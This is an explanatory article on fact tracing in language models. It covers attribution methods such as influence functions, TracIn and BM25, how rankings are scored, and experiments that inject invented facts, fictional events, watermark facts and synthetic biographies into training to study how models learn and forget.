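# Injected Fictional Facts and Natural Knowledge in Tests of Fact Tracing

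## What fact tracing tests measure and why researchers inject invented facts

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents that taught a language model a given fact. Language models learn to predict text from a corpus of billions or even trillions of words. When a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", a fact tracing method should identify the documents in that corpus that supplied the answer. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named the task and built its first quantitative benchmark in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. Fact tracing is part of the wider field of training data attribution, which scores training documents by their contribution to any output of a model.

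To test a fact tracing method, researchers need to know which training documents taught the model a fact. Nobody knows this for ordinary knowledge, so researchers add invented facts to the training data and check whether the method finds the documents that contain them. The test's usefulness depends on whether these injected facts behave like natural facts, which the model learned from ordinary text.

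### Learning by small steps

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a passage, $L$, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The value of $-\log p$ is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01, and 0 when $p$ is 1.

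The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, is a list with one entry per parameter, which records how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Training moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z_t, \theta_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the training example at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Real training runs average the gradients of many examples at each step and use optimizers that rescale the result, but the principle is the same. Pretraining is the long first run on a general corpus, and fine-tuning is any shorter training afterwards on narrower material.

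Language models learn facts gradually, over many training steps. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into the pretraining of an open model and measured the probability of the correct completion after every step. The probability jumped when the model trained on a passage and fell again while it trained on other text. A fact the model appears to know may therefore be the sum of many small gains, each partly lost. This is why several documents usually contribute to a model's knowledge of a fact, to different degrees.

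### What counts as a fact, and as its source

Researchers in this field usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Carleton College, country, USA). *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tests models on such triples using a sentence template for each of 97 relations. For this triple, the model is given "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and has to supply the object. The model counts as knowing the fact if its completion matches an accepted name for the object. This rule involves a judgement about what counts as knowing. Akyürek and colleagues ask whether a model that gives the right answer with a probability of 10% knows it, and there is no obvious threshold.

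A bigger ambiguity is that the "source" of a fact can mean a document that entails it or a document that influenced the model's prediction of it. A document entails a fact if it states or implies it, which anyone can check by reading the document. A document influences a prediction if training on it changed that prediction, whatever the document says. When Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced their model's correct answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the passage their method ranked highest was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which entails nothing about Munich. Training on that passage may have strengthened a general association between orchestras and countries, or the method may have been wrong. A document can also state a fact plainly without influencing the prediction, because the model already predicted the fact confidently before training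 on it.

Researchers call a credited document a "proponent", whether it influenced the model or entails the fact. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines proponents as training examples with a positive influence score and opponents as those with a negative one. Akyürek and colleagues use "ground-truth proponents" for the examples that express the fact, which is entailment. Much of the appeal of injected facts is that they make the two meanings nearly coincide. If only five documents in the world mention an invented person, those five entail the fact and nothing else could have taught it to the model. The five may still have contributed very unequally, but the answer key gives them equal credit.

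### Three ways to score a document

The oldest of the tools comes from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, started from a counterfactual: how would a prediction change if one training example had been missing? Retraining the model once for every example would answer this, at an impossible cost. They approximated it by giving the example $z$ a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and working out how the best parameters $\hat\theta$ would shift:

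$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It captures how strongly the rest of the training data resists a shift in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a query $q$ (the fact under test) gives the influence function:

$$I(z,q) = -\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

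A negative value means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the loss on the query, so $z$ helped. Many later papers drop the minus sign so that helpful documents get high scores. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted change in the query's loss is $-I(z,q)/n$.

The derivation assumes that training reached the exact minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss (one with a single lowest point), which is not true of neural networks. Koh and Liang found that the prediction closely matched real retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and argued that the scores stay useful when the assumptions fail. $H$ is also very large. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, so every method for large models replaces it with an approximation that takes less computation.

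TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, avoids the Hessian by following training as it happened. Whenever the model trained on $z$, the loss on the query went up or down, and $z$ gets the credit for the total drop over those steps. Because each step is small, a first-order approximation gives the drop at step $t$ as the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients. TracIn is the sum:

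$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the query's gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the learning rate is 0.01. A document with gradient (0.5, −0.1) has a dot product of 0.32 with the query, so a training step on it lowers the query's loss by about 0.0032. A document with gradient (−0.4, 0.3) has a dot product of −0.30, so a step on it raises the loss by about 0.003. A positive dot product therefore means that the update lowers the query's loss, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also explains.

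Nobody stores the parameters of a large model at every step, so TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints and treats each document as if the model had trained on it at each one. Akyürek and colleagues also left out the learning rate and divided each gradient by its length, because otherwise a few documents with very large gradients rank highest for almost every query.

The two formulas can give the same document different scores. Garima and colleagues point out that when a training set holds several near-copies of an example, deleting one of them is likely to change nothing, even though together they mattered a great deal. A score based on deleting single documents is therefore close to zero for each copy, whereas TracIn divides the credit among them. Many pages repeat a fact like Curie's birthplace, so their scores depend largely on which formula is used.

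BM25 is a standard text-search formula that does not use the model. It adds up a score for each word that the query and the document share. Rare words count for more than common ones, and repetitions of a word add less and less, up to a ceiling. The formula also lowers the scores of long documents, which have more chances to match by accident. BM25 measures shared wording, which often goes along with entailment but has no necessary link to influence. Researchers use it as a baseline, and a demanding one, since it takes almost no compute to run.

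### Scoring the ranking

Each of these tools turns a query into a ranked list of documents. Two measures then compare the list with the answer key. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, depends only on the position of the highest-ranked true proponent:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

where $Q$ is the set of queries and $\text{rank}_q$ is that position. Recall at $k$, usually written recall@10 for $k = 10$, depends on how much the top of the list contains, and papers define it in different ways. For Akyürek and colleagues it appears to be the share of all true proponents that reach the top ten. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues count the queries with at least one entailing passage in the top ten. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, likewise accept any valid source. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data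 Attribution*, let the cutoff follow the key: if $N$ documents state the fact, recall@N is the share of them among the top $N$.

Suppose three documents state the fact behind query A, and a method ranks them 2nd, 5th and 14th. One document states the fact behind query B, and the method ranks it 4th.

| Measure | Query A | Query B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.38 |
| Recall@10, share of proponents found | 2/3 | 1 | 0.83 |
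| Recall@10, at least one found | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Recall@N | 1/3 | 0 | 0.17 |

The same two rankings score anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00. The highest possible score on the share-of-proponents version is also low when many documents state each fact. On the invented facts in Akyürek and colleagues' FTRACE benchmark, a list of ten documents scores only about 8% even when nearly all of them are true proponents.

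The pool of candidates affects the score as much as the definition does. Akyürek and colleagues could not feasibly score every training example, so they ranked the true proponents of each query against about 300 distractors. They note that the resulting MRR is an upper bound on what the method would achieve over the full set. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues ranked all 19.6 million sentences in their collection, so a score from one setting is a poor guide to the score in the other.

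### The missing answer key

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues trained their model on 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens. Labels for their 1.2 million facts came from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia sentences automatically annotated with the facts each one expresses. On average, 2.5 sentences in T-REx entail a given fact, but the labels cover only the openings of Wikipedia articles. The training corpus had no labels, so the researchers used a second language model to judge whether a passage entailed a fact. They checked 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages by hand, and found that 13% of the accepted passages did not entail the fact and 11% of the rejected ones did.

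Even perfect labels would record only whether a document entails a fact, not how the document affected the model. Measuring that effect would require removing the document and repeating the full pretraining run. Removing a single page about Curie would probably show nothing, because dozens of differently worded pages give her birthplace. A model may also learn a fact indirectly. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu.

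Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hubble* that when researchers only study a finished model from outside, it is hard to tell whether the model memorized a sentence because the sentence is simple or because the corpus repeats it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that naturally occurring datasets are unsuitable for tests of tracing unless researchers add to them or divide them up to supply a ground truth.

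### Novel fact injection

Akyürek and colleagues proposed a remedy called novel fact injection. They look for facts that a trained model does not know, turn each into training examples, and fine-tune the model until it memorizes them. Since the model fails on a fact before fine-tuning and succeeds afterwards, the new examples must have taught it that fact, and the researchers know which examples go with which fact.

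The simplest form of the recipe uses real facts that the model gets wrong, but this brings back both the Honolulu problem and the need to set a threshold for "knowing." Invented facts largely avoid these problems. Most are novel facts, about people or things that do not exist and that the model has learned nothing about. Others are contradictory facts, which conflict with something the model already learned. Papers often call these counterfactual facts.

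Even an invented fact can be partly guessable. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested models on four-option multiple-choice questions about made-up events before the models had trained on any documents describing those events. The weakest model scored about 25%, the chance rate, but larger models did better. A good text predictor can guess some details of a made-up story because they are plausible. Random strings, such as the canaries that privacy auditors plant in training data, are much harder to guess, but they also resemble facts much less.

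Researchers take precautions to make sure that their documents are the only source of the invented facts. Yu and colleagues added new tokens to the model's vocabulary as names for invented functions. Li and colleagues used a language model to discard article titles that seemed to refer to something real. Wei and colleagues deleted 7,540 documents from their corpus that matched text they were about to insert.

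There are five main ways to get an invented fact into a model, and they differ in how closely they imitate ordinary pretraining.

| Way of injecting | What researchers do | Example | Main difference from natural learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | Train it further on documents that state the invented facts | Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented functions and sorting rules, with up to 50 documents per fact | The facts come last, in a small dataset made for the purpose |
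| Continued pretraining | Train a finished model on running text, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining | Li and colleagues trained nine open models on 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles and reworded versions of them | The model passes over a small invented corpus three times, with no ordinary text mixed in |
| Resuming a public checkpoint with its original data | Restore a model saved partway through pretraining, with its optimizer state, and replace part of some batches | Chang, Park and colleagues inserted passages into OLMo, an open model, every 100 steps, up to ten times each | All encounters with a fact fall within a short stretch of training |
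| Inserting text throughout a full pretraining run | Splice passages into the corpus before training starts | Wei and colleagues inserted passages and templated biographies from 0 to 256 times each | Most repetitions are exact copies |
| Training from scratch on a synthetic corpus | Train a small model on generated text alone | Synthetic biographies of invented people | The model has no natural knowledge, and is far smaller than commercial models |

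Fine-tuning and continued pretraining both add training to a finished model, so the distinction between them is partly a matter of naming. The methods differ more clearly in cost. Anyone with one good graphics processor can fine-tune a small model dozens of times, changing one condition each time. A full pretraining run is so expensive that researchers have to fit all their conditions into one run. Wei and colleagues did this by randomizing which texts to insert and how often. They also trained twin models on the same corpus without the insertions, so they could attribute differences between a passage that appears 16 times and one that never appears to the repetition. The inserted text came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller of their two corpora, and did not reduce general ability. Of the five designs, this one comes closest to the conditions under which a model learns natural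 facts, though its largest model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for a commercial model like Llama 3.

### Assumptions behind the substitution

A result on injected facts can be generalized to natural facts only if the two are alike in the ways that affect the result. There are at least five such ways, and authors rarely list them.

- Models learn both in the same way. A real city arrives surrounded by related knowledge about its country, its language and its people, and an invented function name arrives with none. The training may differ too: Yu and colleagues, like many others, use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones frozen.
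- Models keep both equally well. Later training wears a fact away unless something repeats it. A test straight after injection catches the fact at its freshest, whereas a natural fact in a finished model has already survived whatever followed it.
- Similar numbers of documents support both. If one document states an injected fact, deleting it deletes the fact, and the answer key is short. Natural facts range from a single mention to many thousands.
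- The wording is equally natural. Documents that researchers generate from a template, or that all contain a name found nowhere else, give a text search like BM25 an easy trail to follow. Ordinary pages about Curie share their vocabulary with pages about other physicists.
- The model meets both at comparable times. An injected fact often comes at the very end of training, where the saved checkpoints are. A model may have learned a common natural fact early on, and by the final checkpoint the gradient for that fact has nearly vanished, an effect known as saturation. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suspect this of the most frequent facts in their corpus.

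Benchmarks tend to break several of these assumptions at once, which makes their disagreements hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some fact tracing benchmarks and loses to them on others, and that nobody can identify the cause while the corpora, queries and tasks all differ. Their benchmark holds the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the documents at a time. This separates the effect of repetition from that of misleading wording, but only for invented facts that an already trained model learned by fine-tuning.

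## How an injected passage is learned and forgotten during pretraining

A model learns most of its natural facts in pretraining, so the most direct way to study how it learns an injected fact is to inject one during pretraining, as Chang, Park and colleagues did with OLMo. OLMo's developers publish its checkpoints and the exact order of its training text, so the researchers could resume training as it had originally gone. They restarted the 7-billion-parameter version after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter version at similar points.

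### Three depths of learning

The researchers had GPT-4 write the 120 passages, using extracts from Wikipedia as templates and replacing every named entity with an invented one. One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, under a prime minister called Zorgon. The researchers injected 40 of the passages into pretraining ten times word for word, another 40 ten times in different paraphrases, and the last 40 only once. Each training step used about 4 million tokens, so the 100 steps between repeats contained roughly 420 million tokens of other text.

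The researchers wrote 15 probes for each passage, five at each of three depths. A probe is an unfinished sentence that the model should complete with a short phrase. A memorization probe copies a sentence from the passage without its ending, such as a sentence about Martian political reform that should end in "Zorgon's leadership". A semantic probe rewords the sentence but should be completed with the same phrase. A composition probe draws on several sentences and avoids the passage's own vocabulary where possible. One mentions the government's diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter and should end in the name of the resulting treaty, the Mars-Ganymede Pact.

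For each probe $q$, the researchers tracked $\ell(q;\theta_t)$, the log probability that the model gives the correct ending at step $t$. Training on a passage does not have its full effect at once, because the optimizer blends each gradient with earlier ones. They therefore looked for the highest value of $\ell$ in the 50 steps after each encounter. If $t_i$ is the step of the $i$-th encounter and $m_i$ is the step of the peak that follows it, the effectivity of the encounter is the size of the jump:

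$$E(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{m_i}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak of the last encounter, $m_N$, where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the model just before the first encounter:

$$R(q,t) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{m_N+t}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{pre}})}{\ell(q;\theta_{m_N}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{pre}})}$$

Suppose the correct ending has a log probability of −8.0 before the model has seen the passage. Just before the tenth encounter the value is −4.2, and soon afterwards it peaks at −3.0, so the effectivity of that encounter is 1.2. If the value has dropped to −6.5 by 1,500 steps later, it is still 1.5 above its starting point, compared with 5.0 at the peak. Retainability is therefore 1.5 divided by 5.0, or 0.30.

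The model seems to retain more when the results are given as log probabilities than as plain probabilities. The probability of the correct ending rose from 0.03% to 5%, then fell to 0.15%, so the model kept only about 2% of the gain. Chang and colleagues did not test whether the model ever produced the correct ending itself, and at 0.15% it almost never would.

### Jumps and decay

The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern of jumps and decay at all three checkpoints. The jump was largest on memorization probes, smaller on semantic probes and smallest on composition probes. When the model was trained on paraphrases instead of exact copies, the gap between memorization and semantic probes almost disappeared. Exact copies produced larger jumps on all three types of probe, but by 2,000 steps exact copies and paraphrases had led to similar levels.

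The first encounter with a passage usually had the largest effect. The larger model gained more per encounter than the smaller one. The amount of earlier pretraining made no clear difference, even when the researchers gave all three checkpoints the same learning rate. They conclude that longer pretraining teaches a model more facts because it repeats more of them more often, and that the model does not get better at learning from a single reading.

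*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) disagrees with this last point. It argues that as pretraining proceeds, a model draws on fewer of its "memory vectors", the stored patterns that its layers combine, so new knowledge keeps overwriting the same few vectors. The paper tested this by taking checkpoints from different stages and training them further on text from new domains. That is different from inserting single passages into the original mixture, so both results could be right.

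Retainability fell along a nearly straight line when Chang and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The decay constant $a$ is the share of the gain lost each time the number of elapsed steps grows tenfold. It was 0.25 for memorization probes on exact copies at the checkpoint after 500 billion tokens. On the fitted line, the model keeps about 60% of its gain after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000 steps, and has lost all of it after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens.

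The paper calls this a power law, but the line is straight with only the time axis logarithmic, so it reaches zero, which a power law never does. Chang and colleagues argue that if the corpus repeats a fact at intervals longer than the line takes to reach zero, the model loses each gain before the next one arrives and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They call this interval the learnability threshold and use it to explain why models are poor at rare facts. The estimated zero points for the larger model run from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. The researchers tracked forgetting for only 1,500 steps, about 6 billion tokens, so even the nearest zero point is more than ten times as far out as the data extend. If the true curve flattens out, there may be no such threshold.

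### Do exact repeats fade faster?

Chang and colleagues also report that a model forgets exact repeats faster than paraphrases, and they suggest this as a reason why removing duplicates from a corpus improves models. At the original batch size, the larger model had a higher decay constant for exact repeats in seven of nine comparisons (three depths at three checkpoints). The result is weaker in their other runs. These are the decay constants at the checkpoint after about 500 billion tokens:

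| Probe | 7B model, batch of 2,048: exact / paraphrased | 7B model, batch of 128: exact / paraphrased | 1B model, batch of 2,048: exact / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.26 |
| Semantic | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Composition | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.19 / 0.19 |

Paraphrases have an advantage only in the first column. The two groups also contained different passages, which may explain some of the difference. Studies of synthetic biographies give stronger evidence that models need varied wording to learn facts in a usable form.

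Batch size had a clearer effect. With batches of 128 sequences, each encounter produced a larger jump, probably because a passage makes up more of a small batch, but the gain faded sooner. The estimated zero point for memorization of exact copies fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Much of that drop comes from measuring in tokens, since a small batch holds a sixteenth as many. Measured in steps, the zero point fell from about 25,000 to about 11,000.

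The learning rate also affected forgetting. The model forgot exact repeats more slowly at the latest checkpoint, where the learning rate was less than half that at the middle one, but this advantage disappeared when all checkpoints had the same learning rate. When a fact appears in training therefore affects how long the model retains it, which also creates problems for attribution methods.

### What 2,500 steps leave open

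The experiment lasted 2,500 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, while OLMo's full pretraining covered 2.5 trillion. It therefore shows how well the model remembers a passage shortly after reading it, but gives little evidence about whether a fact would survive the remaining 99% of a run.

The experiment also did not compare the injected passages with natural facts. That would have required writing probes for real facts that first appeared in the same batches and checking whether the model learned and forgot them in the same way. A new fact about a real city might last longer because later text about the city and its country could reinforce it. Contradictory text could make the model forget it faster. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold probably varies with the number of related facts in the corpus and with conflicts between older and newer text. Their passages contain only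 novel facts, so the experiment does not test injected facts that contradict earlier learning.

The passages also differ from ordinary articles in style. GPT-4 wrote them under instructions to begin and end every sentence with a named entity and to avoid pronouns, and many of them are about space travel. Ordinary articles use names less often, and fewer of their sentences end in a phrase that is convenient to test.

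Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, addressed the short time span by keeping four of Chang and colleagues' passages in the corpus throughout pretraining, in thousands of paraphrases. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested the model on questions about the passages. It doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training if the probability of the right answers was below a target, and halved the number if the probability was above it. The target rose steadily from 0 to 0.08.

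By the end, the probability was 0.05 and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per passage. If a paraphrase is about 300 tokens long, the model saw about 20,000 paraphrases of each passage. That is only 0.003% of the corpus, but it is far more than ten, and it suggests that a small model needs a lot of repetition to retain a dense passage over a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that their paraphrases, generated by a small, cheap model, may teach less than natural text does.

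They also followed three batches of ordinary training text in the same run. The model's predictions of a batch improved sharply just after it trained on that batch, and then much of the improvement disappeared. The rise and fall that Chang and colleagues saw therefore also occurs with ordinary text. This is the closest thing to a comparison with natural facts, but it is a loose one because a batch average covers every token and few tokens state facts.

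### Recalling the wording and recalling the fact

A model can reproduce a passage without being able to use the facts in it, and it can learn the facts without reproducing the passage. *FictionalQA* is a dataset that Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed to tell these apart. They generated it with GPT-4o in stages:

1. The model wrote 100 short premises for invented events, each built around a given year and some random words.
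2. It expanded each premise into a structured sheet of people, places, dates and causes.
3. It turned each sheet into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.
4. It wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in all.
5. It tried to answer each question without seeing the document. The researchers dropped the questions it got right, along with exact duplicates, which left 3,036.

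They then trained several open models of up to 8 billion parameters on batches that were 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. They tested recall of wording by giving a model the start of a document and checking whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. Models learned to do this for documents they had been trained on many times, but almost never did it for documents held out of training. The researchers tested recall of facts with their multiple-choice questions, none of which appeared in the training data.

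The gap between the two kinds of recall was clearest when models trained on the structured sheets alone. These models soon predicted the sheets almost perfectly but improved least on the questions, although a sheet states the facts more plainly than any article does. Models trained on varied documents improved most. The comparison is not quite fair, because there are far fewer sheets than documents, so the models went through the sheets many more times. Still, it shows that low loss on the training text can be a poor sign that a model has learned the facts.

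The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two-thirds of the events and then asked it about all of them. The most important result for fact tracing came from the events it had never read about.

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events held back from training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

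Nearly all of the improvement also appeared on facts the model had no chance to learn. The researchers conclude that the model mostly learned general patterns in the fictional text, such as what kind of answer tends to be right, and that only the remaining half a point could plausibly come from learning particular facts. A control model trained only on web text did not improve, so the fictional text did cause the gain.

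Part of the explanation is a flaw in the questions. The wrong options came from a pool of answers to other questions, and a smaller model chose those that fitted grammatically. The option "Western and Eastern" appeared in almost a third of the questions, and the untrained model often preferred it. Among the questions that the model learned to answer, it had first chosen that option in 26% of cases for training events and 30% for held-back events. A model that only learns to reject this option can therefore appear to have learned a fact. Even with those cases excluded, the model learned similar shares of the questions it had first got wrong, 21% for training events and 19% for held-back events.

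Kirchenbauer and colleagues found it hard to write realistic fiction with a language model. They had to tell GPT-4o to avoid quantum entanglement, time travel and space travel. Many questions were still duplicates, and some differently worded questions had the same answer because several documents described the same detail. Documents about separate events also seem to overlap more than intended. The researchers settled on 5% fiction in each batch because the models simply memorized the text when it made up half or all of the batch. That is still a much larger share than an injected passage would have in pretraining, and they leave open whether the same documents would have any visible effect at 0.0005% of a trillion-token corpus.

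### Invented facts as watermarks

A copyright holder could hide an invented fact in a web page and later test whether a model knows it, which would be evidence that the developer trained on the page. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, using the Heritage Pie, an invented Argentine dish of pheasant, okra and papaya. They trained models with 160 million parameters on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus a varying number of documents about the pie.

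Their test compares the model's loss on the true statement with its loss on 1,000 control statements that name other countries and ingredients:

$$z = \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{watermark}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the controls. A model that has learned nothing about the pie should score around 0, and a score below −1.7 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The controls are a better baseline than a simple probability because the model may assign a high probability to "Argentina" in any sentence about a country.

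Density had the largest effect. With 256 documents, the score passed −1.7 at every document length, and longer documents reached that score with fewer copies. Length no longer mattered when there were many documents. As added ordinary text grew the corpus toward a billion tokens, the same number of documents produced a weaker memory, an effect known as corpus dilution. Larger models had stronger memories up to 256 documents and weaker ones beyond that, perhaps because 100 million tokens is too little to train them properly.

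Facts with more attributes also gave stronger scores. Cui and colleagues suggest that denser information is easier to memorize, but some of the increase comes from how the score is calculated. Averaging over more attributes narrows the spread of the control losses, so if a model favours each true attribute equally, going from one attribute to four would double the score without the model remembering any one of them better.

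At first, exact copies of one document gave the strongest memory scores, followed by paraphrases, then separately written documents, then separately written documents in different styles. The differences shrank as the number of documents grew. This fits the larger immediate jumps that Chang and colleagues saw for exact copies. However, developers routinely remove duplicated text from their corpora, and varied documents are more likely to survive this. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a standard filter for exact repeats deleted about half of the copies of a templated text but did not remove the varied documents about the pie.

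To test whether the memory survives later training, the researchers continued pretraining the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about the pie. They then trained it for one pass over a set of trivia questions, as a stand-in for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The score weakened only from −5.4 to −4.6, and the model named the right attribute in 76.5% of its answers to direct questions. However, one pass over trivia is much milder than the post-training of a commercial assistant. The model had also just been trained on the documents, at a density of roughly one token in 200, so this result does not show that the memory of a few mentions early in pretraining would last.

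### Many short documents for each fact

Most of these designs repeat a fact in a handful of long passages, but the web tends to state a fact briefly in many places. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, imitate the web more closely than earlier work. They invented 2,048 simple facts, such as that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 documents per language, averaging about 20 tokens, in the style of advertisements, forum replies, news items and blog posts. They scattered the documents at random through the whole pretraining run of models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters, and tested each fact with five multiple-choice questions.

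In a small model trained on a single language, accuracy was 34% with no exposure and rose to 96%. Most of the rise came within the first 300 exposures, and accuracy levelled off near 1,000. Studies of natural corpora find much slower learning. Gaber and colleagues suspect that those studies count every document that mentions an entity, including many that never state the fact.

A thousand exposures is a very high density for the small model, however. It trained on about 7 billion tokens, so the fact appeared about once every 7 million. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need about two million statements of the fact to match that spacing. The documents also repeat, since there are only 200 to 300 of them and 1,000 exposures therefore use each one three to five times. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed far more repetition to reach 25%, but each of their passages contained dozens of details and their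 model had to produce the answers itself.

The main purpose of the study was to find out whether a model that reads a fact in one language knows it in another. Gaber and colleagues gave each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each of two languages and fitted a line to the results:

$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

$N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B, and the ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the effect of a foreign exposure relative to a native one. In the small English and Arabic model, the ratio averaged 0.9%. In one fit, 1,000 exposures added 49 percentage points to accuracy when they were in the language of the question and 0.3 points when they were in the other language. The ratio was still only 5.9% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

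Grammar and culture do not explain the gap. The researchers trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, and the model did not transfer knowledge between them. When they replaced each Arabic word with its English dictionary equivalent but kept the Arabic word order, the ratio rose to 12.6%. That figure depends on fitting a straight line to a curve that flattens. A fit that allows for the flattening gives a ratio of 0.5%, but ranks the conditions in mostly the same order. Under either fit, an Arabic document can entail a fact and have almost no influence on the model's answer in English.

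Gaber and colleagues repeated the study with common human names instead of invented words, to check that rare names were not causing the result. The pattern across languages was the same, but the learning curve was much flatter. Accuracy was already 60% before the model had read any injected documents, and it rose to about 87%. They suspect that real people with the same names had contaminated the test, or that the generated questions were too easy to guess.

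## Synthetic biographies as a controlled stand-in for real text

When a model is trained on web text, researchers cannot tell which of the billions of words helped it learn an injected passage. They can avoid this problem by writing the entire training corpus themselves. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of fictional people, so they knew every fact in the corpus, how often it appeared and in what words. Many later studies of how models learn facts use their corpus, bioS, or a variant of it.

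### The bioS corpus

A program generates profiles for 100,000 people. It draws first, middle and last names from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000, and rejects any full name already in use. It then draws a birth date from 67,200 possibilities, a birth city from 200, a university from 300, a major from 100 and an employer from 263. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always the location of the employer's headquarters, so only five of the six are independent.

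The program writes six sentences for each profile, one per attribute, by filling in a template chosen from 46 to 52 alternatives. In the basic version, each person has one biography of about 73 tokens, and the attributes always come in the same order. Other versions give each person two or five biographies with newly chosen templates, shuffle the sentences, or repeat the full name in place of pronouns. In a related corpus called bioR, a Llama model writes the biographies in freer prose.

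Independent draws mean that a model cannot work out someone's university from their birthplace. The amount of information in a profile is also known exactly:

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47 \text{ bits}$$

A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), compares model architectures by how many bits they reliably store after 100 exposures to each person's biography.

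### Memorized but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies until it predicted the attributes in them with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they asked the same questions about the other half. They had trained the model on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

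| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7% overstates how well the model did. It got 33% of birth dates right, probably because the date always comes straight after the name, and always answering "New York" would get 13.7% of work cities right. Those two attributes would account for nearly 8 of the 9.7 points. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after training on each biography 1,350 times.

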